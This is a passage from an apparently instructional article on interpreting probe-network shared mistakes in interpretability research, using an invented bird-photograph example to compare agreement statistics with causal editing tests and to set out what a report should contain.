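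The researcher measures each photograph's difficulty using outside networks trained on photographs with the feet painted over. By this measure, 500 photographs are easy and 500 are hard. The feet probe and each of the three networks are right on 90% of the easy photographs and 60% of the hard ones. Each is therefore right on 75% of the 1,000 photographs. Both this accuracy and the number of photographs are in line with Klein and colleagues' advice.

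### Network A: difficulty alone

Network A names birds by their plumage and ignores the feet. Within each difficulty level, its mistakes are independent of the probe's.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Only the probe wrong | 45 | 120 | 165 |
| Only the network wrong | 45 | 120 | 165 |
| Both right | 405 | 180 | 585 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

If she ignored difficulty, she would expect 62.5 joint mistakes by chance and find 85. The pooled kappa of 0.12 has a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.19, and unrelated readers would produce a value this far from zero in only about one experiment in 7,000. The result would survive a correction for searching through many layers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of components tested. With 26 layers, this is equivalent to multiplying the p-value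 by 26, which gives only 0.004. The correction doesn't remove the result because it guards only against chance findings, and chance didn't cause this excess.

Within each level, the joint mistakes match chance exactly (500 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 and 500 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 80), so the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 1. Silcocks (2005), in *An easy approach to the Robins-Breslow-Greenland variance estimator*, explains how to calculate its uncertainty. For each level, a, b, c and d are the four counts in the table from top to bottom, and n is their total. Then define P = (a + d)/n, Q = (b + c)/n, R = ad/n and S = bc/n. If R₊ and S₊ are the sums of R and S over the levels, the variance of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

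(sum of PR) / 2R₊² + (sum of PS + QR) / 2R₊S₊ + (sum of QS) / 2S₊².

For network A, this is 0.030, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 1.41.

She can't conclude from this that network A ignores the feet, although we know it does. A network that used the feet would also make few mistakes because of them if it represented them correctly on almost every photograph.

### Networks B and C: one loss of detail, two mechanisms

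In networks B and C, an early layer loses fine detail in 50 of the easy photographs and 200 of the hard ones. Network B relies partly on the feet, and the lost detail makes its representation of them wrong. Network C relies on the bill instead. The lost detail makes its representations of both the bill and the feet wrong, but its later layers never use the representation of the feet.

The probe and the network make mistakes at the following rates in both cases. Within each row, their mistakes are independent.

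| Photographs | Number | Probe wrong | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, detail lost | 50 | 82% | 55% |
| Easy, detail intact | 450 | 2% | 5% |
| Hard, detail lost | 200 | 88% | 70% |
| Hard, detail intact | 300 | 8% | 20% |

On the easy photographs, the expected number of joint mistakes is 50 × 0.82 × 0.55 + 450 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 23. The same calculation gives 128 for the hard ones. The researcher can't see which photographs lost detail, so all she has for either network is this table:

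| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 128 | 151 |
| Only the probe wrong | 27 | 72 | 99 |
| Only the network wrong | 27 | 72 | 99 |
| Both right | 423 | 228 | 651 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

There are 88.5 more joint mistakes than the overall accuracies predict. Difficulty accounts for 22.5 of them, as it did in network A, and the other 66 remain after controlling for difficulty. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 6.6, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 9.3.

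The combined odds ratio doesn't show that the odds ratio is 13.3 for easy photographs and 5.6 for hard ones, although kappa is 0.40 for both. Silcocks points out that the Mantel-Haenszel estimate assumes a common odds ratio, while the corresponding significance test doesn't. The researcher should therefore report both odds ratios next to the combined one. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes a similar practice in medicine, where researchers group patients by the severity of a disease and test whether raters agree equally well in each group. Here, whether agreement differs between easy and hard photographs depends on whether it is measured by kappa or the odds ratio.

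### Why agreement can't separate B from C

Every agreement measure for these tables uses the same eight counts. Networks B and C have identical counts, so they have the same kappa, correlation, odds ratio, p-value and confidence intervals. Testing a million photographs would only narrow the intervals around the same values, because the two mechanisms produce the same error rates.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a language model. One layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse a request, but an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal.

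The control probes from earlier don't help here either. A probe for thin twigs in the background would share mistakes with network C because of the lost detail, but it would share just as many with network B. Excluding the photographs with a misrepresented bill would remove the agreement in both networks, since the bill and the feet are always misrepresented in the same photographs.

The tables omit which wrong species each network predicts, but that information may not be enough to distinguish network B from network C. If network B fails to detect a mallard's webbed feet, it should tend to predict a species without webbing. If network C fails to detect the flat bill, it will probably predict a species with a pointed bill, and most of those also lack webbing. Only species with a duck's bill and unwebbed feet, or with webbed feet and a different bill, could distinguish the networks this way,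 and there may be too few of them.

### Editing the feet

The researcher picks 400 photographs that the probe and the network both got right. For each one, she changes the network's representation of the feet to the wrong kind, then counts how many answers switch as predicted, to a species with that kind of feet. She repeats the test on the same photographs with random edits of the same size and counts the same kind of switch.

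| | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted switches after the feet edit | 260 (65%) | 24 (6%) |
| Same switches after a random edit | 20 (5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Difference in percentage points | 60 | 1 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 55 to 65 | −1.4 to 3.4 |

The intervals assume that 10 photographs in each network switch under both edits. Asiaee recommends paired comparisons because the difference often varies less when both edits use the same items. With separate photographs for the random edits, the interval for network C would extend about 3.2 points on either side of the estimate instead of 2.4.

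The intervals also assume that she decided on 400 photographs in advance. If she had watched the results come in and stopped when they looked convincing, she would need an interval that stays valid however often she checks. The simplest one in Asiaee's paper extends 28 points either side of the estimate after 400 photographs. Network B's 60 points would still be clearly above zero, but network C's result would be almost uninformative. Methods that adapt to the variance of the data can give much narrower intervals, about a quarter as wide in one of Asiaee's comparisons.

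### What the result for network B means

About 240 of network B's 400 answers changed because of the feet, rather than just because the edit disturbed the layer. The intervention distinguishes network B from network C, which agreement couldn't do.

The edit also had about the same effect as the network's natural misreadings. At the invented rates, network B names the wrong species on 55% of the easy photographs where it misrepresents the feet and on 70% of the hard ones, so 65% is a plausible result for a mixture. If the edit had switched nearly every answer, it would probably have been stronger than anything that happens on ordinary photographs. As a further test, correcting the network's representation of the feet on the 250 photographs it got wrong should repair about 125 of them, since it would have made the other mistakes anyway.

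Results from real networks are rarely this clear. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their test of a truthfulness probe, using half of the statements to rank the features and the other half to test the effect of removing them. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 12% of the answers, and removing those that mattered only to the probe changed 8.5%. This gap is much smaller than the one between 60 points and 1 in the simulation.

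Tiwari and colleagues also confirmed that the edited model still answered "true" or "false" every time. The bird network would always pass an equivalent check because it always outputs some species. A better check would be whether its new answers still fit the bird's other features, for example whether the answer changes from a small brown duck to a small brown bird without webbing.

The claim about network B still assumes that the edit didn't work through a dormant pathway. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists this assumption among those that researchers should state.

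### What the result for network C means

The 1-point difference for network C is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the feet have no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes inferring no effect from a non-significant result as a persistent error in the life sciences, since a real effect can also go undetected when the data are too few or too variable.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes how to support a claim that an effect is negligible. The researcher specifies the smallest effect that would matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one in each direction, to see whether she can reject effects at least that large. At the usual 5% level, she can reject both if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the smallest effects that would matter in each direction.

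She can use the table of shared mistakes to decide how small an effect must be to count as negligible. At equal difficulty, network C is wrong 40 percentage points more often when the probe is wrong than when it is right (46% compared with 6% on easy photographs, and 64% compared with 24% on hard ones). If misread feet caused all of this difference, deliberately misrepresenting the feet should switch at least about 40% of the answers. A sensible bound is a tenth of that, or 4 points. The 90% interval for network C runs from −1.0 to 3.0 points, so the effect is negligible by this standard. She would need more photographs to use a bound of 2 points.

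She also has to show that the edit worked. If validation probes detect the new kind of feet on 380 of the 400 photographs, in both the edited layer and later ones, an incomplete edit or a surviving copy is an unlikely explanation. But Canby and colleagues found a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity in all the leading methods they tested. A more thorough edit of the feet may therefore disturb the bill too, and in network C this would produce switches that make it look as if the network uses the feet.

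The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the activations that represented the objects, but swapping those parts didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The researcher should therefore repeat the edit at earlier layers before concluding that network C doesn't use the feet. She can also edit the bill. If correcting it repairs about 125 of the network's 250 mistakes, she has found the cue that explains the agreement.

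### What to report

Researchers often leave out the assumptions behind causal claims. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating these assumptions, though they chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them. Joshi and colleagues assessed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. That figure is uncertain because language models that repeated the assessment gave values from 34% to 66%.

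A report of a shared-mistakes test should contain:

- **The claim and its scope.** Joshi and colleagues' checklist asks what the researcher measured, whether the claim is about association or causation, and which inputs and networks it covers.
- **The items and labels.** Medical guidelines from 2011, which *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* applies, ask for a full description of how researchers sampled both the cases and the raters. Here that means the photographs, the source of the labels, the probe's training data and the measure of difficulty.
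- **All four counts at each difficulty level.** *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* recommends giving the counts along with kappa. The report should add confidence intervals and the highest kappa that the accuracies allow.
- **The search.** This includes every layer, probe and concept tried, the rule for choosing among them and the rule for stopping.
- **The edit.** Readers need its formula, size and layer, the results of random edits on the same items, and the validation probes' readings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* also asks for thresholds, data and code.
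- **The assumptions.** Lin and Liu ask researchers to test at least one and to explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. For network B, an important one is that the edit leaves the bill alone.

The table gives the strongest claim that each combination of results allows, provided the edit passed its checks.

| Agreement at equal difficulty | Feet edit compared with random edits | Claim allowed |
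|---|---|---|
| None (network A) | Not done | Difficulty explains the shared mistakes. Whether the network uses the feet is unknown. |
| Clear (B or C) | Not done | Something besides the measured difficulty makes the probe and the network fail together. |
| Clear (B) | Many more predicted switches | The network uses the feet on photographs like these, and misreading them probably causes some of its mistakes. |
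| Clear (C) | Difference within bounds set in advance | The edited representation has at most a negligible effect, so the agreement probably has another cause. |
| Clear | Not significant, but the interval extends beyond the bounds | The agreement is real, but the edit doesn't settle its cause. |
| None | Many more predicted switches | The network can use the feet, but there is no sign that misreading them causes its ordinary mistakes. |
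| None | Difference within bounds set in advance | Neither test found evidence of use at this layer. The network may still use the feet elsewhere. |
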